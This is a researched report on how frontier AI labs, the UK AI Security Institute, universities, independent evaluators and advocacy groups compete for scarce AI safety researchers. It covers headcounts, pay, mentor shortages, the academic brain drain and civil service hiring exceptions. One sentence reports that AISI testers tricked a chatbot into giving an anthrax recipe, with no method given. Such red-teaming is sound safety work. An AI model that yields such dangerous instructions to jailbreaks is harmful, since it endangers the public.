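# Competition for AI safety researchers among frontier labs, government institutes and independent groups

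## The employers, what they pay and which people are scarce

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as training a model to behave as its developers intend (alignment) or testing it for dangerous abilities before release. The rest concerns the rules that companies and governments set for these systems. Perhaps a thousand people do this work full-time, and far fewer have the experience to lead it. Five kinds of employer compete for them. Some exist partly to check the others, so where experienced researchers work affects who can test the companies' models and who is free to say publicly that a test went badly.

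Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work on the premise that a model's builder is best placed to fix it, because the builder can change the training, watch the model in daily use and hold back a release.

Government institutes test models on the public's behalf and give officials technical advice that is independent of the companies selling the models. One of the largest is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body the British government set up in 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how four experts there tricked a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax in spring 2026. AISI shares the problems it finds with the companies so they can fix their models. Its American counterpart is the Center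 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

Universities train many of the researchers other employers hire, and their professors can largely choose what to study and publish. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2026) lists independent critique and ethical scrutiny among the distinct roles of academic research.

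Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research, test the labs' models so that regulators and the public have some evidence that the developer didn't produce. They need people good enough to find what a lab's own testers missed. They also need the labs' permission to study a model before release or to see its internals.

Advocacy groups, which campaign for laws, limits or changes in company conduct, also need technical people. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine AI companies, and those grades are of little use unless someone involved can read a safety framework and judge whether its tests are meaningful.

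### How many people there are

Counts of safety staff depend heavily on who qualifies, as the estimates for OpenAI show. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work) and that about 16 remained. An itemised list of the whole field from September 2025 gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and 10 in governance. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted around 200 safety staff at the company. OpenAI was growing quickly, but not eightfold in six months, so most of the gap must come from different definitions of safety. A narrow count covers research on controlling future systems, while a broad one may also include the staff who block misuse of today's products.

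OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson described the figures as a rough estimate and, according to Mentat, did not disclose a counting method. The staff were spread unevenly. OpenAI had 200 and xAI had two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

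The 2025 list is the fullest source on the other employers. Its compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated the full-time safety staff of each, mostly from its website. The estimates total about 1,100 people, about 600 of them in technical work.

| Kind of employer | Full-time safety staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs, broad count | about 373 at four companies | Olson, March 2026, method undisclosed |
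| Frontier labs, narrow count | about 110, including a small team at Meta | 2025 list |
| Government institutes | AISI roughly 100 employees | The Star, May 2026 |
| | EU AI Office about 50, CAISI about 10 | 2025 list |
| Universities | about 130 in technical research groups | 2025 list |
| Independent evaluators | METR 31, Apollo Research 19 | 2025 list |
| Advocacy groups | about 80 | 2025 list |

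These are estimates, and people who know the organisations have found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. The list puts the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but a member thought that perhaps a quarter of those people did relevant work and expected other broad research groups to be overcounted too. The compiler accepted that some of the figures might be too high. The list has the Future of Life Institute at 10, while the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported more than 35 full-time staff that December, though not all of them need work on AI. The list also misses academics who do safety research without calling it that, and it includes few Chinese groups. Still, the rough proportions probably hold. On the broad count, the four labs have 373 people, compared with about 420 in all the non-lab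 rows together. METR and Apollo had about 50 between them, so five departures would remove a tenth of their combined staff.

### Pay

The Star reported that AISI's workers, other than senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Technical staff receive this as a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend like any other pay. The employer also pays 28.97% of base salary, but not of the allowance, into a pension, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. This contribution would be about £42,000 if the full £145,000 were base salary, and is less for anyone with an allowance.

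Many of these people walked away from multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

| Job or offer | Reported pay | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff below senior leaders | up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000) | The maximum, not a typical salary |
| AISI pension | 28.97% of base salary, on top of pay | Excludes the talent allowance |
| Company packages that AISI staff gave up | "multimillion-dollar" | No split between salary and equity, and no period given |
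| Outlier: Meta's reported offer to one researcher | $250 million over four years | The researcher had co-founded a start-up that trains AI agents |

Meta's offer, which Schneier and Sanders cite, comes to $62.5 million a year, about 320 times AISI's top salary. The ordinary multimillion-dollar package is a better measure of what a safety researcher gives up by working elsewhere, because Meta was bidding for someone who builds AI agents and hardly anyone in AI gets such an offer. Even the ordinary package is large enough to matter. CAISI's entire funding for 2026 is about $10 million, which would pay about fifty people at AISI's top rate and leave nothing for computers.

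Salary is also the smaller part of pay at a lab whose shares are rising. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second, before dilution from new shares. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, had backed Anthropic early and sold the stake after joining AISI, to avoid a conflict of interest. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right.

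Some researchers also want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company goes public, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Others expect AI to automate much of their work and think their skills will earn a premium for only a few more years. That gives them a reason to take a lab job now and go into public service later, even if they find the work at AISI more appealing.

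### What employers offer besides money

Top researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. The article covers AI researchers in general, but the first two priorities also apply to safety work, because experiments on very large models need a lot of computing power and a safety method has no effect until someone puts it into a product. Labs also have teams that have worked together for years, which a new institute can't assemble quickly.

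AISI offers some of the same things. On its recruitment page, it promises pre-release access to several frontier models, ample computing power and research without product pressure. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. Although it is a government body, AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their top models. It also shares much of its work only with certain agencies and firms, so a researcher who mainly wants to publish may do better at a university.

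Employers also differ in how well their policies protect staff who speak out. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. On protection for staff who go to the media after other channels fail, or when the public is in imminent danger, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5, and Anthropic and Meta 0. On whether a policy states that confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports, Google and Anthropic scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a zero may mean that a policy doesn't cover the matter, not that it forbids anything. Even so, safety researchers at most of these companies have less assurance that they can speak out than tenured professors do.

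In economics, a compensating wage differential is the extra pay that makes up for a job's drawbacks, or the pay a worker will give up for its attractions. If a researcher would be equally happy with $200,000 in a job that bans publishing and $160,000 in one that allows it, the freedom to publish is worth $40,000 a year to that person.

Measuring this is harder than it looks. Able scientists tend to get offers that are better paid and also more scientific, so a comparison across people can suggest that scientific freedom costs nothing, or even that it comes with a bonus. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) got round the problem with data on postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. Stern compared the offers that the same person received. In its simplest form the comparison is

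ln(wage of offer j to person i) = aᵢ + b × (science in offer j) + error

where aᵢ, the researcher fixed effect, absorbs whatever makes person i valuable to every employer. What remains, b, is the change in pay that goes with a more scientific job for one and the same person. Stern found it to be negative: the more an offer let the biologist take part in science, the less it paid. The result held among non-academic offers alone, so it isn't just a matter of universities paying badly. It depended critically on the fixed effects, which is what one would expect if ability had been hiding the trade-off.

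Schneier and Sanders cite studies in which industry research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20% less than comparable jobs that prohibit it. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach note in an abstract on the same trade-off that many firms let their scientists publish, so the choice between higher pay and publishing arises within industry as well as between industry and universities.

A similar trade-off between pay and open science seems plausible in AI safety, but the discount is much larger. AISI's maximum of $195,000 is about 90% below a package of $2 million a year, and a taste for open science worth about 20% of pay could not account for that gap. The people who accept it must place an unusually high value on public service or plan to stay only a while, and some at AISI do call their time there a "tour of duty". Stern's biologists also gave up money to get more science, whereas a frontier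 lab can offer an AI researcher both more money and better equipment. That leaves other employers to compete mainly on freedom to publish and public authority.

Lower pay may have the advantage of putting off people who come only for the money. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about such recruits. Schneier and Sanders advise universities not to join the bidding, and instead to raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs, limit the growth of star salaries, and give credit towards promotion for advising governments or maintaining public software. That might keep more young researchers, but it seems less likely to keep a senior one who has an offer from a lab.

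### Which people are scarce

Employers have enough applicants but lack people to supervise them. One estimate from spring 2026 projected that training fellowships would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, about twice the size of the whole field according to the 2025 list.

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Its main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can mentor juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so an organisation with money and many good applicants may still be unable to grow. It responds by hiring only people who need little supervision, can set their own research agenda and can contribute at once, and every other organisation wants the same people. The juniors it turns away don't get the experience that would make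 them senior.

More funding won't fix the shortage quickly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, partly to support independent testing and safety research. If the field is limited by a lack of supervisors, some of any such money will go into bidding for people who already work in it. Suppose one senior researcher can guide four juniors. A group that loses that researcher also loses the juniors' supervision, and a salary budget alone doesn't replace either.

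Scarce supervision also makes employers cautious about whom they trust. The interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some found three-month fellowships too short to separate people who can work independently from those who do well only under close guidance. Relying on personal connections favours candidates who are already inside the network, and employers probably overlook some capable people outside it.

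Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Frontier labs also have two kinds of technical safety staff. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into production systems, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Implementation work requires the skills of a senior software engineer and can't be learned outside a frontier lab, so labs fill these jobs largely from their own engineering staff. Moving those engineers into safety takes nobody from AISI or METR, so the competition is mostly for researchers.

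In governance, many technically strong candidates don't know how a government works, including which agencies exist, how a legislature differs from an executive department, and when a proposal has a chance. People learn much of this only by working in government. GovAI, a research centre that trains people in this field, describes the same shortage of expertise in its *Annual Report 2025*. A record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships that year, while AI companies and government bodies sent it a growing number of requests for advice. MATS did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so its account of governance rests on less evidence.

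The MATS findings are a summary of impressions, with no count of how many interviewees said what, and MATS chose the organisations itself. MATS also has an interest in the subject, because it trains junior researchers and relies on donations. But a shortage of places for juniors is not an especially convenient finding for MATS to report, which is some reason to believe it.

AI may be making the imbalance worse. Interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because seniors notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. At the time of the interviews, organisations still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Within two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors for this work and more people with the judgement to choose what is worth testing. The timing is uncertain because MATS had not formally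 checked how the forecasts in its 2024 survey turned out.

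## Universities: professors and doctoral graduates who leave for AI companies

When a professor joins a company, the field loses a teacher as well as an outside researcher. Economists have tracked these moves through payroll and publication records. Their data are fairly good, but they cover AI researchers in general, and safety researchers are a very small part of that group.

### Where new doctoral graduates go

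The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020, according to Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in Science in 2023. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), quotes newer figures from Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field. Between 2011 and 2022, the share going to companies rose from 40.9% to 70.7%, while the share going to academia fell from 41.6% to 20%. Most of the shift had therefore happened by 2020, before the release of ChatGPT.

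The share of new AI PhDs who went into academia halved between 2011 and 2022, so the number of graduates would have had to double for universities to hire as many as before. Universities would then have had about twice as many doctoral students to supervise, with no increase in the number of new staff hired each year.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched researchers who had published AI papers to US Census Bureau employment records. It tracked the employers and earnings of 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021, whether or not they kept publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry in a given year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s.

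At the later rate, a department of 100 would lose about 16 people in five years. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later, so perhaps five of the 16 would return. The department would shrink unless it could fill the other posts.

Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher from their first paper, so a doctoral student on a university payroll who graduates into a company job counts as leaving academia, just as a professor would. They define "industry" as every employer outside higher education. Older researchers who left often went into healthcare, and a professor who joined METR would also count as moving to industry. The 68% therefore does not measure how many people work for AI companies, let alone frontier labs.

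The study also found that, among academics under 40, the yearly rate of moves to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed flat. Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of this rise may come from Google crossing the age threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be counted among these older firms, and the data stop in 2021, when both were hiring far fewer people than they do now.

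### Who leaves

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced careers using the affiliations listed on papers instead of payroll data. They recorded each researcher's affiliation year by year and counted a change from a university to a company as a move. The method works across borders, but it misses anyone who stops publishing when they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that many movers publish much less, so the method probably misses moves to the most secretive employers.

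Jurowetzki and colleagues used a survival model to find out what predicted a move. The model estimates the chance that a person still in academia this year will leave in the next. Researchers in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and those whose work was cited more were more likely to leave. Some researchers moved from companies back to universities, but the net flow was towards industry.

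*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. For a top-cited researcher about five years into a career, the chance of leaving for a company in the next year was 100 times that of a researcher with ten years' experience and average citations. Sanders and Schneier (2026) quote this figure in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, the Nature version of their essay on the AI brain drain.

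The 100-fold ratio compares two small groups that differ in both career length and citations, so it does not mean that young researchers in general, or highly cited ones in general, are 100 times likelier to leave than others. If each difference accounted for a tenfold gap, the two would multiply to 100. The ratio also comes from two probabilities in a statistical model and does not show how large either is. Because a yearly chance can't exceed 100%, the veterans' chance can't exceed 1%. If it were 0.1%, one in ten of the young stars would leave each year, a serious loss for a department, but if it were 0.01%, only one in a hundred would.

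Other data suggest that age alone explains a modest part of the ratio. In the American payroll records, academics under 40 left at about six times the rate of older ones, according to 爱范儿's summary. That is far below 100, even though the age gap is wider than the one between a five-year and a ten-year career. Most of the ratio probably comes from comparing the most cited researchers with average ones.

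Citations could predict a move because companies use publications to find people, or because able researchers both publish well and get offers. To separate these explanations, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. If the two groups are alike, any later difference in their careers comes from the publication itself. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

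That is a large effect for a single paper, given that the usual yearly exit rate is around 3%. It also means that the open publication system, run largely by academics working as unpaid reviewers, helps companies choose whom to recruit. After a publication, men were more likely to go to top firms, while female students and postdocs were more likely to get tenure-track jobs.

### What happens to their work and their students

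Jurowetzki and colleagues compared changes in citations for researchers who moved to companies and those who stayed. A mover's citation rank rose by about 5 points at first and then fell by about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the gain would disappear after about seven years, and the researcher would then rank lower than if they had stayed. The early rise may reflect a company's name and computing power as much as better research.

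*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of the literature, reports a gloomier result from the 2025 study: researchers produce less cited, less novel and less disruptive work the longer they stay in industry. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. These measures only cover published work, so a company scientist whose best ideas stay secret will look less original than they are.

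Akcigit and colleagues have the strongest evidence on output, because they could still see people who had stopped publishing. They compared academics who moved to companies with academics who moved to another university, so that everyone in the comparison had changed jobs. In simplified form, their model is

output of person i in year t = aᵢ + g + b(τ) × (moved to industry τ years ago) + error

where aᵢ is a fixed effect for the person, as in Stern's comparison of job offers, and g absorbs whatever affects everyone of the same age in the same field and year. The remaining term, b(τ), is the extra change among people who chose a company. Three years after the move it was −1.04 for papers. The model for counts works in logarithms, so this translates to exp(−1.04) − 1, or about 65% fewer papers a year. The chance of publishing anything at all in a year fell by 30 percentage points. Patents rose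 by 530%, but from a very low base, since the chance of having any patent in a year rose by only 6 points.

The two groups were on similar paths before they moved, which makes it more believable that the job caused the fall in publishing. This doesn't prove it, because people who already wanted to build products might have published less anywhere and would also have been more likely to choose a company. Still, such a large fall is hard to explain by that preference alone.

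Miserocchi and colleagues estimate the total loss at about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. The count is a crude measure because many of the missing papers would have mattered little. But other researchers can check a published paper, which they can't do with an internal report.

Less is known about the students who stay behind. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) identified 221 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Jin's 2019 talk on the work at a Stanford workshop described exponential growth in departures since 2010, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020). Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised less money.

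Gofman and Jin tested whether shocks to the university or the city, such as a university's decline or a local economic slump, could have caused both the departures of professors and the fall in the number of students who became founders, and concluded that this was unlikely. The effect was significant for tenured professors, professors at top universities and those who worked on deep learning. Their students would lose the most knowledge that they couldn't easily get elsewhere, which also suggests that the loss of teaching contributed to the fall.

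Gofman and Jin favour the explanation that students learn less AI once the expert has gone. This should apply to future evaluators as much as to future founders, although testing models for dangerous abilities is very different from founding a company. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on evaluators. If it exists, hiring one professor could reduce the supply of safety researchers several years later, even if that professor never worked on safety.

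### The departures of 2026

In 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors joining AI labs. Its rough count of all current and former professors at four leading companies was more than 80, according to 爱范儿. The count of 22 doesn't by itself show a surge, because Gofman and Jin's 221 departures average about 15 a year, with more in the later years, and the two counts cover different employers.

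The better evidence that departures have sped up comes from people in the departments. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply that year, according to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese summary of the story, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July.

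Professors join AI labs under different arrangements. Jain went on academic leave and can return. When the story appeared, it was unclear whether Koyejo would take full leave or keep teaching. Counting these cases as resignations overstates the permanent loss, but leave is often less temporary than it sounds. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, was still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins, according to BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026). Gonzalez expects most colleagues who went to AI labs on leave to stay in industry, because it is hard to give up a lab's resources for a university with very little equipment.

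Students can be worse off for a while when a professor takes leave than when one resigns, because a department often can't make a permanent appointment to a post whose holder may come back.

Some of the year's best-known recruits had not been AI researchers. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in mathematics in July and minutes later announced a move to OpenAI's safety division. The move took a mathematician from Toronto and added one person to safety work, without depriving an independent evaluator of a tester or the public of a critic of OpenAI.

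Tiku reports that between May and July, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI's effect on jobs. They will now produce research for decision-makers in government and business while working for companies with a large stake in the findings. All three had strong records as independent scholars, so in this case the companies did hire people who had been assessing their industry from outside. How much the public loses depends on who takes up the work. Many other labour economists can study employment data, so these professors seem easier to replace than someone who can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model.

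### Whether fewer academics means less scrutiny

Sanders and Schneier argue that the outflow threatens academics' role as independent critics and research driven by curiosity instead of profit. Akcigit and colleagues also raise concerns about independent scrutiny, but their data don't measure it. Having fewer academics would reduce scrutiny only if those who leave would have examined the companies' systems, those who remain don't make up for them, and nobody outside universities does the work instead.

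Most of the departing researchers probably weren't scrutinising AI companies. AI professors mainly work on making systems perform better, and only a small minority test commercial models or study their effects. The argument that these departures weaken outside scrutiny is therefore more indirect, and rests on what academics choose to study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several analyses which found that AI research, especially when companies take part in it, has concentrated on a limited number of tasks and methods. Ahmed told MIT Sloan that industry's benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, increasingly shape the whole field's agenda. If outside researchers adopt the tests that companies prefer, they are less likely to notice what those tests leave out.

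That is evidence of narrower research but not necessarily of less criticism, because a field could work on fewer methods and still criticise them harshly.

Inside a company, management can also change what a scientist works on. 爱范儿, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google DeepMind reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors within a year. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system, spent a period on a team building coding models before leaving for Anthropic. Google's Pushmeet Kohli replied that the science team had widened its work without changing direction. Even by his account, the company decided what these scientists would do next, which a university could hardly do to a tenured professor.

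Academics who stay may also have ties to companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that 9.9% of academic AI researchers held a second job in 2001–2016 and 11.5% did in 2017–2021. Second jobs in industry supplied 6.3% of academic AI researchers' total earnings in the first period and 7.6% in the second. These shares are modest, but they come from payroll data, which leave out consulting fees, research grants and free computing time. Grants and computing time may matter more to someone running a laboratory. The figures are therefore best read as a minimum for financial ties, and they don't show whether those ties changed what anyone published.

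Universities that are independent of companies can still face political pressure. Sanders and Schneier point to American universities' loss of federal funding and to threats of investigation, and they urge universities to defend their researchers against political as well as corporate interference.

Evaluators, AISI and advocacy groups now provide much of the scrutiny of frontier models, so it continues when a professor leaves for an AI company. But these organisations can't easily replace the protection of tenure. An evaluator that embarrasses a lab risks losing access to its next model. Tenured professors who work with public models can criticise the lab without that risk.

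Open models are important for independent scrutiny because anyone can download their weights and study them without a company's permission. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain had worked on training methods for small open models before going to DeepMind. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, warned in the same coverage that losing such people to companies with closed models would weaken Western open-source AI. That may threaten independent scrutiny more directly than the fall in papers does, although the evidence for it so far is a handful of cases.

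Some research is possible only inside a frontier lab, which is a good reply to Sanders and Schneier. According to 爱范儿, academic groups built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and fewer than 10% in the 2020s. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind because frontier safety research required data, computing power and a budget that the university didn't have. If Dragan could not have done that research at Berkeley, the move deprived the public of a professor but not of that research.

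Chandar and Frazier (2026), at Stanford and the University of Texas, draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. They note that lab staff use models months ahead of the public ones, and warn that as colleagues leave for the labs, society risks losing the expertise to govern what the labs build. On their argument, each remaining outside expert becomes more valuable as the gap between what insiders and outsiders can see widens. Both arguments can be right because they concern different work. Dragan's applies to work on a model's training and internals, while Chandar and Frazier's applies to advising legislators, teaching and judging a company's public claims, which require expertise more than a large computer.

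Before ChatGPT, labs including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group let established academics keep a part-time university position, so that they could teach and supervise students while using a company's equipment. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that professors disagree about whether these joint posts have become rarer. One at New York University blames competition for talent for a decline, while others have seen no change. A joint post lets a professor keep teaching, but it does much less for scrutiny of AI companies, since the professor is still paid by one of the companies that most need criticism.

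Sanders and Schneier also claim that the companies are wrong to bid for star researchers. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 that found larger collaborations had more impact, and they recommend that universities build strong teams and public projects such as Apertus, a Swiss language model with open code, weights and training data. Some readers of Schneier on Security were unconvinced. One who had moved from an elite American university to a large industrial laboratory found far better teamwork there and argued that a star can improve the work of everyone around them. Another thought that competition for grants rewards people who write good proposals and drives out good researchers.

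These are anecdotes, but the first points to a gap in the argument. Big teams do better work, but that doesn't show that their members are interchangeable, and DeepMind is one of Sanders and Schneier's own examples of a strong institution. Their advice to universities still holds, because a university can't win a bidding war whether or not stars are worth the money. It is less useful to a department that has just lost the one person able to supervise its safety students.

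## The UK AI Security Institute

Like universities, AISI can't outbid frontier labs, but it has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its technical staff grew from about 30 in its first year to more than 100. The later figure is slightly inconsistent with the estimate of roughly 100 for its whole workforce, but AISI has clearly grown substantially.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its researchers are civil servants. This brings them close to ministers, but it also put AISI under hiring rules that made it hard to recruit from AI companies.

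### Hiring without an open competition

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, which means advertising a post, letting anyone eligible apply and appointing the best candidate. This stops ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends, but it usually takes months. AISI wanted people who were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces open competition.

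The Commission can also waive the requirement. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows an exception where the needs of the civil service justify one, or where the job is part of a government employment scheme. AISI relies on the exception for temporary appointments.

The Commission had to approve exceptions for senior posts in advance, so an exception alone didn't make hiring fast. In a review of exceptions, the Civil Service Commission (2024) set the threshold at pay band 2 of the senior civil service, the level of a director. A lower-ranking post also needs approval if its salary reaches that band's minimum. This salary test matters for AISI because the technical talent allowance may raise the pay of an engineer who manages nobody to a director's level.

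In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Commission, and together they tried out an arrangement called Class Approvals. It works like this:

1. DSIT makes a business case to the Commission. For AISI, it argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the rest of government didn't have people with the necessary skills.
2. The Commission approves a class of appointments before anyone knows who will fill them. It limits the types of role and sets conditions on how AISI recruits.
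3. AISI finds candidates and puts them through several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. AISI appoints the successful ones for a fixed term, without applying to the Commission again.
5. DSIT reports the appointees at regular intervals, and every six months the Commission publishes the names of those at pay band 2 and above.

The Commission now checks the method of appointment instead of each person appointed. It began with a small number of appointments, allowed more once AISI had shown that it reported them properly, and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

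The main risk is favouritism, because AISI recruits from a small community in which many people know one another, and the Commission learns who got a job only after AISI has filled it. Holding multiple interviews and publishing the names both reduce this risk. AISI also advertises vacancies openly. Its advert for a research post, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, gave applicants until 8 March 2026. Other people may therefore have had a chance to apply even when AISI used an exception.

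Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, said the process had let AISI "compete successfully" for people whom employers worldwide want. Leung and the Commission designed the scheme, so their praise is not independent, and the Commission gives no figure for how long AISI's hiring now takes. AISI's growth is better evidence that the scheme works, although its large budget must also have helped.

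### Who the exceptions brought in

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* covers April to September 2025, plus a few appointments recorded that October. Of the 33 people it lists across government, 15 went to AISI.

Seven of the 15 do research or data science, including Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment. Four are software engineers or manage them. The other four are the head of testing, the chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and a technical engagement lead. Unlike a frontier lab, AISI has no large engineering department, so it also has to compete for software and security staff whom any technology company might want.

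All 15 have temporary appointments of 24 months. The other 18 people on the list are on secondment, meaning they are on loan to the government from another employer. A lawyer seconded to the competition regulator, for example, can return to their law firm after five months. AISI's recruits generally have no job to return to, so they will be looking for work at about the same time as AISI is trying to replace them.

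The list understates how many people AISI hires because it leaves out anyone below the pay threshold, anyone whose name is confidential and anyone hired through open competition. DSIT's *Response* to a request for information about its August 2024 hiring said that many of its recent exceptions were short-term technical staff at AISI. The three people in that month's figures were all in middle grades. A second *Response*, covering July and August 2024, includes a member of AISI's technical staff in one of those grades, with the name withheld. Neither set of records gives previous employers, so they can't show how many recruits came from labs.

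Two-year terms mean that AISI must hire many people simply to stay the same size. For a steady headcount,

hires needed per year = number of staff ÷ average stay in years

If AISI has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, it needs to hire 50 people a year to stay that size, or 25 if they stay for four years. Short stays also mean that staff have less experience at the institute. If everyone stays for exactly two years and people arrive at an even rate, half the staff have been there for less than a year.

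Appointments can last longer than 24 months. AISI can ask the Commission to extend a senior appointment, and the Commission's rules allow some temporary staff to be made permanent by exception. AISI's turnover therefore depends on how often it uses these routes, and it doesn't appear to publish how often it does.

Some AISI staff have stayed and been promoted. Jade Leung worked on AI governance at OpenAI before joining AISI. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the promotion and a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

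AISI found its new managers in government circles. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete would become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. Both had long advised on technology policy, and de Zoete had helped set up AISI. People who can run a government body are much easier to find outside the labs than people who can lead its research, so AISI probably depends on the labs most for its senior scientists.

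### Geoffrey Irving

Geoffrey Irving's move from DeepMind is the best-documented case of a senior scientist leaving a lab for AISI. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023, started at AISI the following April as a research director, and later became chief scientist.

One of the two main reasons Irving gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI. Every technical approach still had important problems to solve, so governments and the public needed to understand the risks and coordinate on reducing them.

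Irving's other reason was that he thought an additional experienced researcher would make a bigger difference at AISI than on a lab's safety team. In his view, all safety work was short of people, but technical work close to policy was shorter still, especially of senior researchers. He discussed the choice with many people, and all but one thought AISI was the better option. Irving said his argument held only at the margin, and that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher moved towards policy.

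Irving also felt uneasy at the labs, where technical safety work makes models safer but can also speed up AI progress as a whole. He believed the benefits were often worth it, but he found the arguments uncomfortable to live with every day, and moving to AISI was a relief. For someone who feels this way, part of a lab's higher pay only compensates for a drawback that the AISI job doesn't have.

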